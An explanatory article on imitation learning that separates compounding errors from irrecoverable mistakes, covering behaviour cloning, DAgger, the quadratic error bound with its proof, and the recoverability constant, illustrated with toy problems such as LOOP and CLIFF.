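# Irrecoverable mistakes and compounding errors in sequential decision-making

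## Learning by imitation and the two ways it fails

Imitation learning trains a machine to make a series of decisions by showing it how someone competent makes them. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm, a computer records what the person saw and did at each moment, and a learning algorithm fits a rule to the recordings. The approach suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to program. After training, the machine acts alone. Each action changes the situation it faces next, so one error can affect everything that follows, in two different ways.

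Suppose a car has learned to steer from recordings of a careful driver and is following a mountain road with a drop on one side. In one run, it steers a little too far to the right and leaves the lane centre. The driver rarely did this, so the view from the new position is unlike almost anything in the training data. The car then makes errors more often and drifts further out, where the view is even less familiar. Throughout this drift, a modest turn to the left would bring it back, and the driver would make that turn without thinking. In another run, the car makes an error of the same size at a bend with no barrier and goes over the edge, after which even the careful driver could not recover it.

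When the car drifts from the lane centre, a good action is still available, but the car never learned it. This is compounding error, which grows because earlier errors bring the learner to situations where it errs more, even though good actions remain available. Going over the edge is an irrecoverable mistake, an action after which no available behaviour brings the future cost back near what it would have been. Ross and Bagnell (2014) make the same distinction in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. In their driving example, some actions put even the expert where a crash is inevitable, while others leave the expert able to recover.

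Both failures can occur in one run. A car may drift to the edge of the road through many small errors, each of which the driver could have corrected, before the driver makes a final error that can't be corrected. It is hard to tell what went wrong by inspecting only the wreck.

### States, costs and the imitation gap

An agent's state is everything about its situation at one moment that affects what happens next. For the car, this is its position, heading and speed. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle. The state and action together determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. The University of Washington lecture slides *Imitation Learning* give the example of a robot that has to put a kettle in a sink. Its state consists of camera images and joint readings, its actions are joint torques or velocities, and physics determines the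 next state. The learning algorithm produces a policy, which is a rule that maps each state to an action. The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in one run.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, attach to every state $s$ and action $a$ an immediate cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Zero might stand for a car in its lane and 1 for a car out of it. A whole run then costs between 0 and $T$, and the expected total for a policy $\pi$ is

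$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,C(s_1,a_1)+C(s_2,a_2)+\dots+C(s_T,a_T)\,\big]$$

The subscript $\pi$ means that the policy makes all $T$ decisions itself, so its own actions lead to every state after the first. The distribution of states it visits over a whole run is $d_\pi$. Many papers use rewards, which differ from costs only in sign, but costs are a more natural fit for a subject concerned with damage.

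The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the learner copies. Ross and colleagues used a human for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. If $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, the imitation gap is $J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)$, the learner's expected total cost minus the expert's. (*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the gap in rewards, so it subtracts the learner's total from the expert's.) A developer wants this gap to be small but usually cannot train on it directly, because the data contain the expert's actions and not the costs. Training therefore reduces a stand-in, often the share of states in which the learner picks a different action from the expert, which counts harmless and fatal errors equally.

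The wobble and the swerve differ in their cost-to-go, the expected total cost of taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy to the end of the run. Ross and Bagnell write this as $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, and $\pi$ is the policy followed for the remaining $t-1$ steps.

The words "under a stated policy" are easy to skip, and the whole distinction hangs on them. Suppose a steering error takes the car out of its lane with 900 decisions left, and every step outside the lane costs 1. If the learner keeps the wheel and never finds its way back, the cost-to-go is 900. If the expert takes over and needs five steps to return to the lane, it is about 5. Now suppose the error takes the car over the edge. The cost-to-go is 900 with the learner at the wheel and 900 with the expert. An observer who watches only the learner sees the same 900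 in both cases, and the difference shows up only when someone better takes over. (The recoverability constant, $u$, puts a number on it: the largest extra cost-to-go that one wrong action can cause if the expert drives from then on.)

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy by supervised learning on recorded expert states and actions, with no further interaction. Each recorded state is an input, the expert's action is the target output, and any standard classification or regression method can fit the policy. The classic example is Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a 1989 self-driving system. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes how Pomerleau drove a test vehicle while collecting coarse camera images and steering angles, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image.

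Bagnell also describes a simpler version with a car in a video game. The learned policy soon drives off the road, although it is good by the ordinary tests of supervised learning. Even a linear predictor can fit the driver's steering well, so the predictor is not too simple. It has not just memorised its examples, because its error on held-out recordings is close to its error on the training recordings. A very large training set does not prevent the failure.

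Those tests all use states that the expert visited. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that disagrees least with the expert on average over $d_{\pi^*}$, the distribution of states the expert visits. When the learned policy runs, however, its states come from its own distribution, $d_\pi$. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. A program that sorts photographs comes close enough to this, since a wrong label doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A steering policy violates the assumption because each turn of the wheel affects the next state. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the fact that the learned policy influences the inputs on which it will later have to perform. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is called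 distribution shift or, in many papers, covariate shift.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a policy's past actions can affect its later inputs. An action can change the world, as when turning the wheel moves the car and changes the camera image. The policy can also receive its previous action directly as an input. The paper gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of an expert when to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the policy learns to rely on it. If the trained car then brakes once by mistake, it receives "brake" as its previous action and keeps braking. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal this problem, because the previous action in them is always the expert's.

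A policy that matched the expert everywhere would never stray from the expert's states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the error that remains in practice to three sources: a search that misses the best available policy, too few demonstrations, and misspecification, where no policy the learner can represent matches the expert exactly. For example, a human driver may respond to a hand gesture that the car's sensors cannot make out, so the car could not fully match the driver however many demonstrations it had.

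Recording what the expert does in every possible situation would fill the gap in the data, at least for a learner able to use such recordings. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, judges this infeasible even for problems of modest size and concludes that corrections have to focus on the situations that matter most. Those are the situations the learner gets itself into, which can be identified by letting it act.

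### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011 for doing this. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and return to step 1.

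The loop usually starts with the expert making all the decisions, so the first policy is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. In later rounds the expert may still make some of the decisions during data collection, because early policies, trained on little data, make many mistakes and end up in states that a better policy would never reach. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

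In the basic version, the learner stays in control throughout step 1. As the car heads for the verge, the expert's preferred steering angle is added to the dataset but has no effect on the car, which continues towards the verge. Human experts find it awkward to steer this way, but the dataset therefore includes views from the verge, each paired with the turn that leads away from it. Expert labels collected on states the learner has reached are called interactive supervision. The old data stay in the dataset so that a new policy does not lose what earlier rounds taught.

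Methods related to DAgger are used on current robots. *InfraVLA* (2026) describes a navigation policy that uses images from cameras in the robot's surroundings. After initial training by behaviour cloning, the developers let the policy run until it strays more than a set distance from the demonstrated path. They then pick a random step between the last moment on the path and the moment it went too far, have a supervisor take over there and drive back, and keep only the return for training. Unlike the expert in basic DAgger, this supervisor controls the robot. The method requires that the robot can still return to the path, which is usually true if it has wandered off but not if it has fallen down a stairwell.

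### One growth rate, two causes

Both failures can make the imitation gap grow with the square of the horizon. A longer run has more steps at which an error can occur and more steps afterward on which the error hurts performance, whether the car is lost or has gone off a cliff.

Spencer and colleagues show this with three small decision problems. Each has one good state, where a step costs nothing, and a step anywhere else costs 1. In the first problem a single correct action leads back to the good state, in the second the return takes $k$ steps, and in the third there is no return. Behaviour cloning can incur a quadratic cost in all three, even when a single action would be enough to recover. Every other algorithm can also incur a quadratic cost in the problem with no return. These are worst cases, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory that identifies settings in which guarantees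 for learning from recordings alone do not depend on the horizon.

The usual wording in the literature does little to distinguish the two causes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic factor as "the inability to get back on track once the learner makes a mistake", which fits the lost car and the fallen car equally well. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), on robots that act from camera images, says that after drifting from its training distribution "the policy often cannot recover on its own". That may well be true of the policy, but a person with a joystick might recover in a second. The formulas don't separate the causes either. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) bounds the gap by the supervised error multiplied by a factor $C(H)$, which represents how quickly error compounds over a horizon $H$,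 and either cause could make $C(H)$ large.

If a developer doubles the length of a task and the robot's extra loss quadruples, the developer learns that early errors do a lot of damage. The developer still doesn't know whether a good action was available after those errors, and so can't tell whether more expert labels or a barrier at the edge would have helped.

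## How errors compound when a policy changes what it sees

The quadratic growth comes from a theorem that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose a policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Then, in the form in which Ross and colleagues restate the result,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

A developer can estimate $\epsilon$ from held-out recordings without running the policy. The theorem uses that estimate to bound the imitation gap when the policy does run, but the bound is high. A program that sorts $T$ unrelated photographs with error rate $\epsilon$ makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average, and the theorem's bound for a policy is $T$ times worse than that.

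### Proof of the bound

Suppose an expert always picks the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$. These probabilities average $\epsilon$ over the $T$ steps, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. Suppose also that the learner and the expert run side by side from the same starting state with the same randomness, so that whenever they take the same action in the same state, they reach the same next state.

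1. Until the learner first disagrees, the two runs are identical. The learner can therefore make its first error at step $t$ only if it disagrees with the expert in the state the expert has reached by then, which has probability $\epsilon_t$.
2. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner has made at least one error by step $t$. Then $q_t\le\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t\le T\epsilon$.
3. In runs without an error so far, the learner's cost at step $t$ equals the expert's. In all other runs, the learner pays at most 1 at that step and the expert pays at least 0. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $q_t$.
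4. Adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t\le T\cdot T\epsilon=T^2\epsilon$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the total is only about half as large, because late errors have few steps left to affect. In their lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025) count only the steps that follow each error and get $\epsilon T(T-1)/2$.

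The proof discards most of the detail in step 3. After the learner's first error, it assigns the full cost of 1 to every remaining step, as if the learner could never recover. It doesn't model the drift into unfamiliar states, require a second error or assume anything about what the learner does after the first. The bound therefore holds for a car that returns to its lane at once, one that drifts for the rest of the run and one that falls into a ravine.

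The bound also stops being informative quite early. No run can cost more than $T$, so once $\epsilon$ reaches $1/T$ the theorem promises nothing. In a task with 1,000 decisions, that happens to a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. (The proof counts exact disagreements, which suits a choice between a few discrete actions. With continuous actions such as steering angles, small deviations are nearly unavoidable and can grow exponentially in some systems.)

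Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with the error rate measured on the learner's own states. This version also holds, because the learner makes $T\epsilon$ errors on average and each can add at most $T$ to the total loss. But it loses what made the original useful, because nobody can measure that error rate from the expert's recordings alone.

### LOOP: an error that one action would undo

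Some policies do as badly as the theorem allows. Swamy and colleagues use a small decision problem called LOOP, which they credit to Ross and colleagues. It has three states, and every run starts in $s_0$. The correct action there leads to $s_1$, where the expert stays for the rest of the run, and the wrong action leads to $s_2$, which the expert never enters. In $s_2$, one action leads to $s_1$ and the other stays in $s_2$. Suppose every wrong action incurs a loss of 1 and every correct action a loss of 0.

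Suppose $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$, and the learner behaves perfectly in $s_1$, so that all its error on the expert's states falls on the first step. That step is one of 100, so an average error rate of 0.001 allows an error probability of 0.1 there. The learner makes no mistakes in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, it lands in $s_2$, for which it has no training data, and in the worst case it picks the wrong action at all 99 remaining steps, making 100 mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes per run is then $0.1\times100=10$, which equals $T^2\epsilon$, even though the same policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on held-out recordings.

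If the expert takes over after the first step, it returns to $s_1$ immediately, so the erring run costs 1 instead of 100 and the expected cost falls from 10 to 0.1. The other 9.9 arises because the learner never learned the one action that leads back to $s_1$. If there were no way back from $s_2$, as in Swamy and colleagues' CLIFF problem, the learner's expected cost would still be 10, but the expert could no longer reduce it by taking over.

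The worst case requires a learner that makes the same mistake every time it is in $s_2$, not just one that doesn't know what to do there. A deterministic policy can easily behave this way because it always takes the same action in the same state. If its guess in $s_2$ is wrong and leaves it in $s_2$, it will repeat that guess until the run ends. A learner that tossed a coin in $s_2$ would instead pick the wrong action about once, on average, before it got out, and its expected cost over the whole run would be about 0.2.

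### When the input is the learner's own last output

An older example by Kääriäinen (2006), which Ross and colleagues cite, produces the same growth in a task with no physical surroundings at all. The task is to predict the next item in a sequence from the item before it. In training, the predictor always receives the correct previous item, and it errs with probability $\epsilon$. At test time it receives its own previous output instead, and the expected number of mistakes becomes

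$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$ this comes to about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if the predictor had always received the correct previous item. The formula applies to a sequence with two possible values in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. After the first error, the predictor continues just as reliably from the item it receives, but that item is wrong.

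The car that brakes once by mistake and keeps braking has the same problem. A hypothetical recording shows how little of it a developer would see in testing. Suppose the driver holds the throttle for 50 decisions and then the brake for 50. A policy that repeats the previous action disagrees with the driver only at the switch, the one decision that mattered, so its measured error rate is 1%. On the road, it starts on the throttle and never brakes. Spencer and colleagues describe errors concentrated in the same way in policies that rely on this kind of feedback.

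Engineers have reported this latching in driving systems since 2006, first with steering and later with braking and acceleration. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) attributed it to confusion about causes, in which the policy treats its previous action as a cause of the next one. This would explain why giving the policy more information can make it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues disagree, arguing that the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables. On their account, no hidden common cause was distorting the relationship between state and action, and behaviour cloning would have learned the right rule with unlimited data from every state. They attribute the problem instead to too little data or too restricted a policy, though they accept that a hidden cause would do damage even with unlimited data. The disagreement affects what a developer should try first,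 because better coverage of unfamiliar states can fix a shortage of data but can't reveal a variable that the sensors never record.

### Three regimes of distribution shift

Constructed examples don't show how often errors compound in practice, and practitioners have often found that behaviour cloning works well. Spencer and colleagues explain this by asking whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the demonstrations include the states that the learner will reach. They assume unlimited data, so sampling noise plays no part.

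In the easy regime, some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly. Enough data then drives $\epsilon$ to zero, so $T^2\epsilon$ also goes to zero. The advice is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible enough model.

In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, and the expert never visits some states. Some error is unavoidable, and if an error leads to one of those states, the demonstrations don't show how to return. Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth in error is then inevitable in the worst case unless the learner can ask the expert for help during training.

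Between these lies what they call the Goldilocks regime. The learner still can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. To make "occasionally" precise, they divide the probability that the learner is in a state by the probability that the expert is in it, and require this ratio to be at most some number $C$ everywhere. Behaviour cloning then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min\big(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon\big)$$

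where $u$ is the recoverability constant. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$, $C=5$ and $u=1$, the limit on the gap drops from 10 to 0.5. A simulator can improve on this by showing which demonstrated states the learner reaches more often than the expert, so that training can give them more weight.

LOOP shows why occasional visits by the expert help so much. Suppose the expert spent 1% of its time in $s_2$. A learner that always erred there would have an error rate of at least 0.01 on the expert's states, ten times the 0.001 in the example, and the developer would see it in ordinary testing. Visits help less when $u$ is close to $T$, as it is near a cliff. With $u=100$ in the calculation above, the first term rises to 50, and the guarantee returns to the old limit of 10.

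Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real applications belong in the Goldilocks regime, but they argue that most standard benchmarks don't. They trained behaviour cloning on 25 expert runs in each of seven simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot walk, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. Scores are total rewards, so higher is better.

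| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---:|---:|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

On Ant, behaviour cloning's average score is a fifth lower than the expert's, though the scores vary so much that the difference is hard to interpret. On Hopper and Walker2d, its averages are slightly below the expert's margin of error. On the other tasks it does about as well as the expert, and nothing in the table looks like an error multiplied by the length of the run.

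Spencer and colleagues attribute this to how researchers build such benchmarks. The expert is itself a learned policy, and a learner with a similar model can match it. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results for behaviour cloning, and got reasonable scores by using stronger optimisation and different models. They therefore asked for benchmarks in which the expert and the learner use different kinds of model and disagreement is measured on the states the learner reaches. A good score on the older tasks is weak evidence that a policy will avoid compounding errors on a real road.

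### A guarantee without the horizon

The easy regime assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of demonstrations, even a learner that could match the expert will make some errors, and the 2010 theorem seems to multiply them by $T^2$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning can avoid this if it maximises the probability it assigns to the expert's recorded actions. The number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the horizon when three conditions hold. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. The total cost of a run must stay below some fixed amount $R$, however many steps it has. The complexity of the set of policies the learner chooses from must also not grow with the horizon, which is plausible when one network makes every decision.

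For a deterministic expert and a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, a short argument shows where the horizon goes. Suppose some policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the expert somewhere in a run with probability $p$. The chance that it nevertheless fits all $n$ demonstrations perfectly is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Allowing for every policy in the set, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ any policy that fits all the demonstrations disagrees with the expert in at most a share $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ of runs. A run with a disagreement costs at most $R$, so

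$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of runs. This bound is the same for runs of 100 steps and 10,000 steps, because a longer demonstration also gives more chances to detect a bad policy.

This is compatible with the 2010 theorem. There, $T\epsilon$ bounds the probability of an error somewhere in the run, and the other factor of $T$ is the maximum total cost of a run. The newer bound is also a product of these two quantities, but the error probability comes from whole demonstrations instead of a sum of per-step error rates. If every step can have a cost of 1, then $R=T$ and the gap can still grow in proportion to the horizon. If the learner also needs a separate rule for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the gap can again grow quadratically.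 This fits *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that with $N$ demonstrations of a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning achieves a gap of order $|S|T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. No algorithm can avoid the quadratic factor without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert during training.

The newer argument also assigns the maximum loss to any run that contains an error. It relies on the first error being rare and doesn't depend on whether the learner could recover, so it applies equally to a cliff road and an open field.

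### Misspecification

The argument fails if no policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert, because then no policy in $\Pi$ can fit all the demonstrations once there are enough of them. Some error rate per step remains however much data the developer collects, and longer runs have more steps at which an error can do harm.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in three simulated walking and running tasks, with a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The experts could read the simulator's full state, but the learners had to copy them from only the last three observations, which may not contain everything the expert used. Behaviour cloning did well with the walker and worse with the dog and the humanoid, while DAgger performed best in all three.

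Song and colleagues then varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each horizon and task. To compare tasks of different lengths, they scaled the rewards so that the total for a run was at most 1, and divided the loss by the average error in predicting the expert's actions. On this scale, an imitation gap that grows quadratically with the horizon appears as a rising straight line, and one that grows linearly appears as a flat line. The scaled loss depended strongly on the horizon for behaviour cloning and less so for DAgger, which they think is probably because the tasks allow recovery.

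Foster, Block and Misra had run behaviour cloning on similar tasks with learners that could match their experts, and found little dependence on the horizon. From the two sets of results, Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations. This seems reasonable, but it compares experiments from two papers. A cleaner test would keep the task and the expert fixed while withholding progressively more information from the learner.

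If they are right, a developer whose policy gets worse on longer tasks should be wary of simply recording more of the same demonstrations, which will reduce only the part of the error that comes from a small sample. A better sensor, a longer memory or labels on the states the learner itself reaches might do more.

### When longer memory helps more than correction

Many current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using new camera images, a practice called action chunking. This often improves performance, even though using new images less often should make a robot worse at correcting its errors. A common explanation is that the policy makes fewer separate decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound.

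Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Their policies received two frames of camera images, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new images. If compounding were the main reason to execute several actions without new images, then measures that reduce compounding should make it best to use new images after every action.

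On a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg onto a table, they first varied the number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, compounding did seem to matter, because the policy did best by carrying out four actions at a time even when the expert was a simple program whose choices depended only on what the policy could see. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best number of actions only slightly towards one. They then used a variant of DAgger in which they ran the policy, marked by hand the moment in each failed attempt when an expert should have stepped in, and trained on the expert's corrections from that moment on. Three rounds with 40 corrections each shifted the best number slightly for policies that had learned from the simple expert, but not noticeably for policies whose expert relied on memory.

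Changing the expert had a much larger effect. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions at a time, while policies trained on experts whose choices depended only on the visible situation did best when they observed the scene again after every action. People pause and follow plans that no camera records, and a policy with two frames of memory can't determine how long a pause has lasted. In the table task, the robot repeatedly lined up the leg without ever inserting it. The expert had demonstrated each of these movements. Acting for longer between observations helps because it commits the robot to one course for a while.

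Longer memory worked better still. Trained on 1,000 demonstrations from a program that imitated human pauses and repeated adjustments, the best policies with 12 to 20 frames of memory took a new observation after fewer than four actions and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best two-frame policy, which carried out six actions at a time, succeeded 90.6% of the time.

These experiments measure what determines the best number of actions to carry out blind, which is a narrower question than why robots fail. The corrections often improved the overall success rate even when they did not change that number, so compounding was evidently doing some harm. Zeng and colleagues tested the two measures against compounding only on the table task, though they expect the results to carry over. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that acting blind still helped on a tool-hanging task with an expert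 that needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used too few demonstrations, or that its expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, was less simple than it appeared once the failed attempts were removed.

The robot that keeps lining up the table leg also shows that unfamiliar states don't cause every long failure. A good action is available throughout, but the robot is in a position the expert demonstrated many times. A correction there still leaves a policy that sees only two frames unable to tell whether to line up the leg again or insert it.

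## Measuring whether a mistake can be recovered from

The 2010 theorem charges for every error as if its damage lasted until the end of the run. A year later, Ross and colleagues replaced that assumption with a number that depends on the task. Suppose the learner takes one wrong action and the expert makes every decision from the next step on. The recoverability constant, $u$, is the most that the wrong action can add to the cost of the run:

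$$u=\max_{t,\,s,\,a}\Big[Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a)-Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the error happens, so $T-t+1$ decisions remain, including the wrong one. Both terms are costs-to-go with the expert in control after the current action, and they differ only in that action. The maximum is over every step, every action and every state the learner has some chance of reaching at that step.

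For the car with 900 decisions left, the difference is about 5 if it leaves its lane and about 900 if it goes over the edge. If both errors are possible on the same road, $u$ is at least 900, because it depends only on the worst error.

$u$ can be small even if the expert never completely undoes an error. Ross and colleagues give a condition under which the effect of an error on the expert's later states fades exponentially, at a rate $\delta$ per step. The extra costs then form a geometric series, and $u$ is of order $1/(1-e^{-\delta})$. For $\delta=0.1$, this expression is about 10.5, regardless of the length of the run.

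### Handing over one step later

The derivation of the bound involving $u$ uses a combined policy, $\pi_{1:t}$, in which the learner makes the first $t$ decisions and the expert makes the rest. The expert makes every decision when $t=0$, and the learner does when $t=T$.

1. The imitation gap is the sum of the changes in cost as the handover moves back one step at a time, because everything in between cancels:

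$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big]$$

2. Take one of these changes. Under both policies the learner makes the first $t-1$ decisions, so both arrive at step $t$ with the same distribution of states. Under $\pi_{1:t}$ the learner also decides at step $t$, while under $\pi_{1:t-1}$ the expert does. From step $t+1$ the expert is in control either way.
3. If the learner picks the expert's action at step $t$, the change is zero. If it picks another action, the expected cost rises by at most $u$. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state that the learner has reached at step $t$. The change is then at most $u\epsilon_t$.
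4. Adding up the steps, with $\epsilon$ as the average of the $\epsilon_t$, gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

This bound has the same form as the 2010 theorem with one factor of $T$ replaced by $u$, but $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states rather than the expert's. Estimating it requires running the learner and asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. A low error rate on recordings of the expert therefore doesn't make this bound small.

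### The same loss in LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy and colleagues contrast LOOP, where one action leads back from an error, with a problem they call CLIFF. In CLIFF, the right action keeps the agent on its path and the wrong one drops it into an absorbing state $s_x$, which it cannot leave. Suppose the wrong action and every later step in $s_x$ each incur a loss of 1. An error on the first step then leads to a total loss of $T$ even if the expert takes over immediately, so $u=T$. In LOOP, the expert would return at once, so $u=1$.

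In the earlier LOOP example, with 100 steps, the learner's expected loss was 10. If the expert takes over after the first step, the expected loss is 0.1. Each further decision left to the learner adds another 0.1, so the expected loss is 5 if the expert takes over after 50 steps. The learner goes wrong in a tenth of runs and stays wrong, so it disagrees with the expert in an average of a tenth of the states it visits, and $uT\epsilon=1\times100\times0.1=10$.

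In CLIFF, the same 0.1 chance of an error on the first step also adds 10 to the average cost, no matter when the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the learner makes no other errors on the path and $s_x$ offers only one action, so the learner can't disagree with the expert there. Its error rate on the states it visits is then 0.001, and $uT\epsilon=100\times100\times0.001=10$.

The bound is exact in both cases, but the loss comes from different factors. The LOOP learner makes many errors that each add 1 to its loss, and teaching it the way out of $s_2$ would remove 99% of the total. The CLIFF learner makes a single error that adds 100, and nothing it could learn about $s_x$ would help.

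### What the constant depends on

The costs have to describe the task. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, Ross and colleagues note, $u$ is at most 1. After the wrong action the expert takes over, and it never disagrees with itself. That is just as true at the bottom of a ravine, where a car can match the expert perfectly by turning its wheels whichever way the expert would have turned them. (LOOP's constant is also 1 if the cost is for being in $s_2$, so the contrast with CLIFF doesn't rest on this quirk.)

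The value of $u$ also depends on the expert. Swamy and colleagues make their claim about CLIFF on the condition that the expert never ends up in $s_x$. If the expert would always fall at step 10, a fall at step 1 adds only nine steps of cost, so $u$ drops to 9 even though a fall is still irreversible. A small $u$ means that one error can't make the learner much worse off than the expert would have been, but the expert may itself be unsafe.

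Several papers define the constant slightly differently, and the differences can change its value. Swamy and colleagues write it $H$, a letter that other papers use for the horizon. They call an expert, together with a set $\mathcal F$ of possible cost-to-go or reward-to-go functions, $H$-recoverable if

$$\big|f(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^*(s)}[f(s,a')]\big|<H$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every function $f$ in $\mathcal F$. They use a whole set of functions because an imitation learner doesn't know the true reward. The absolute value means that the definition also counts actions that would beat the expert's. If the expert overlooks a shortcut that saves 40 steps, $H$ has to be above 40, while $u$ ignores the shortcut because taking it does no harm. Swamy and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to picture: the task is $H$-recoverable if any action followed by $H-1$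 expert actions leads to the same distribution of states as $H$ expert actions would have.

*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) counts only losses, as Ross and colleagues do, but uses rewards and calls the constant $\mu$. Its condition must hold in every state, including those the learner would never reach, so a ravine that no route passes raises $\mu$ but does not change $u$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also takes the maximum over all states and replaces negative differences with zero, so $\mu$ lies between 0 and $R$, the largest total reward a run can earn. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses $\mu$ in the same sense, but its printed definition reverses the two terms. Read literally, that definition would limit how far an action can improve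 on the expert, which looks like a slip.

All of these constants are in units of cost or reward, so they change if the units do. Rajaraman and colleagues use this in a proof, where they take a family of problems in which any learner does badly and multiply every reward by $\mu$ divided by the horizon, which makes the problems satisfy their condition. Similarly, if each step at the bottom of CLIFF costs 0.01 instead of 1, a 100-step run has $u=1$, the same value as LOOP, but the learner still cannot climb out. Values of $u$ are comparable only between tasks that measure cost on the same scale, such as 0 for a good step and 1 for a bad one.

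### One step, k steps or no way back

Spencer and colleagues' three small problems differ only in how many actions it takes to return to the good state, and all three follow that scale. The table gives each algorithm's worst-case imitation gap, omitting constant factors.

| Way back to the good state | $u$ | Behaviour cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One action | 1 | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T\epsilon$ | $T\epsilon$ |
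| $k$ actions | $k$ | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T^2\epsilon$ | $kT\epsilon$ |
| None | about $T$ | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T^2\epsilon$ | $T^2\epsilon$ |

FAIL is an algorithm by Sun and colleagues (2019) that needs a simulator and recordings of the states the expert visited, but no further help from the expert. At each step, it looks for a policy whose next states resemble the expert's next states. Its guarantee requires that, wherever the learner happens to be, some policy can bring the distribution of next states back to within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. That is possible when one action leads back. When the return takes $k$ actions, no choice at the current step can satisfy the requirement, and the guarantee lapses. (Spencer and colleagues' caption names FAIL here, while their text names ALICE, a wider family in which they include it.)

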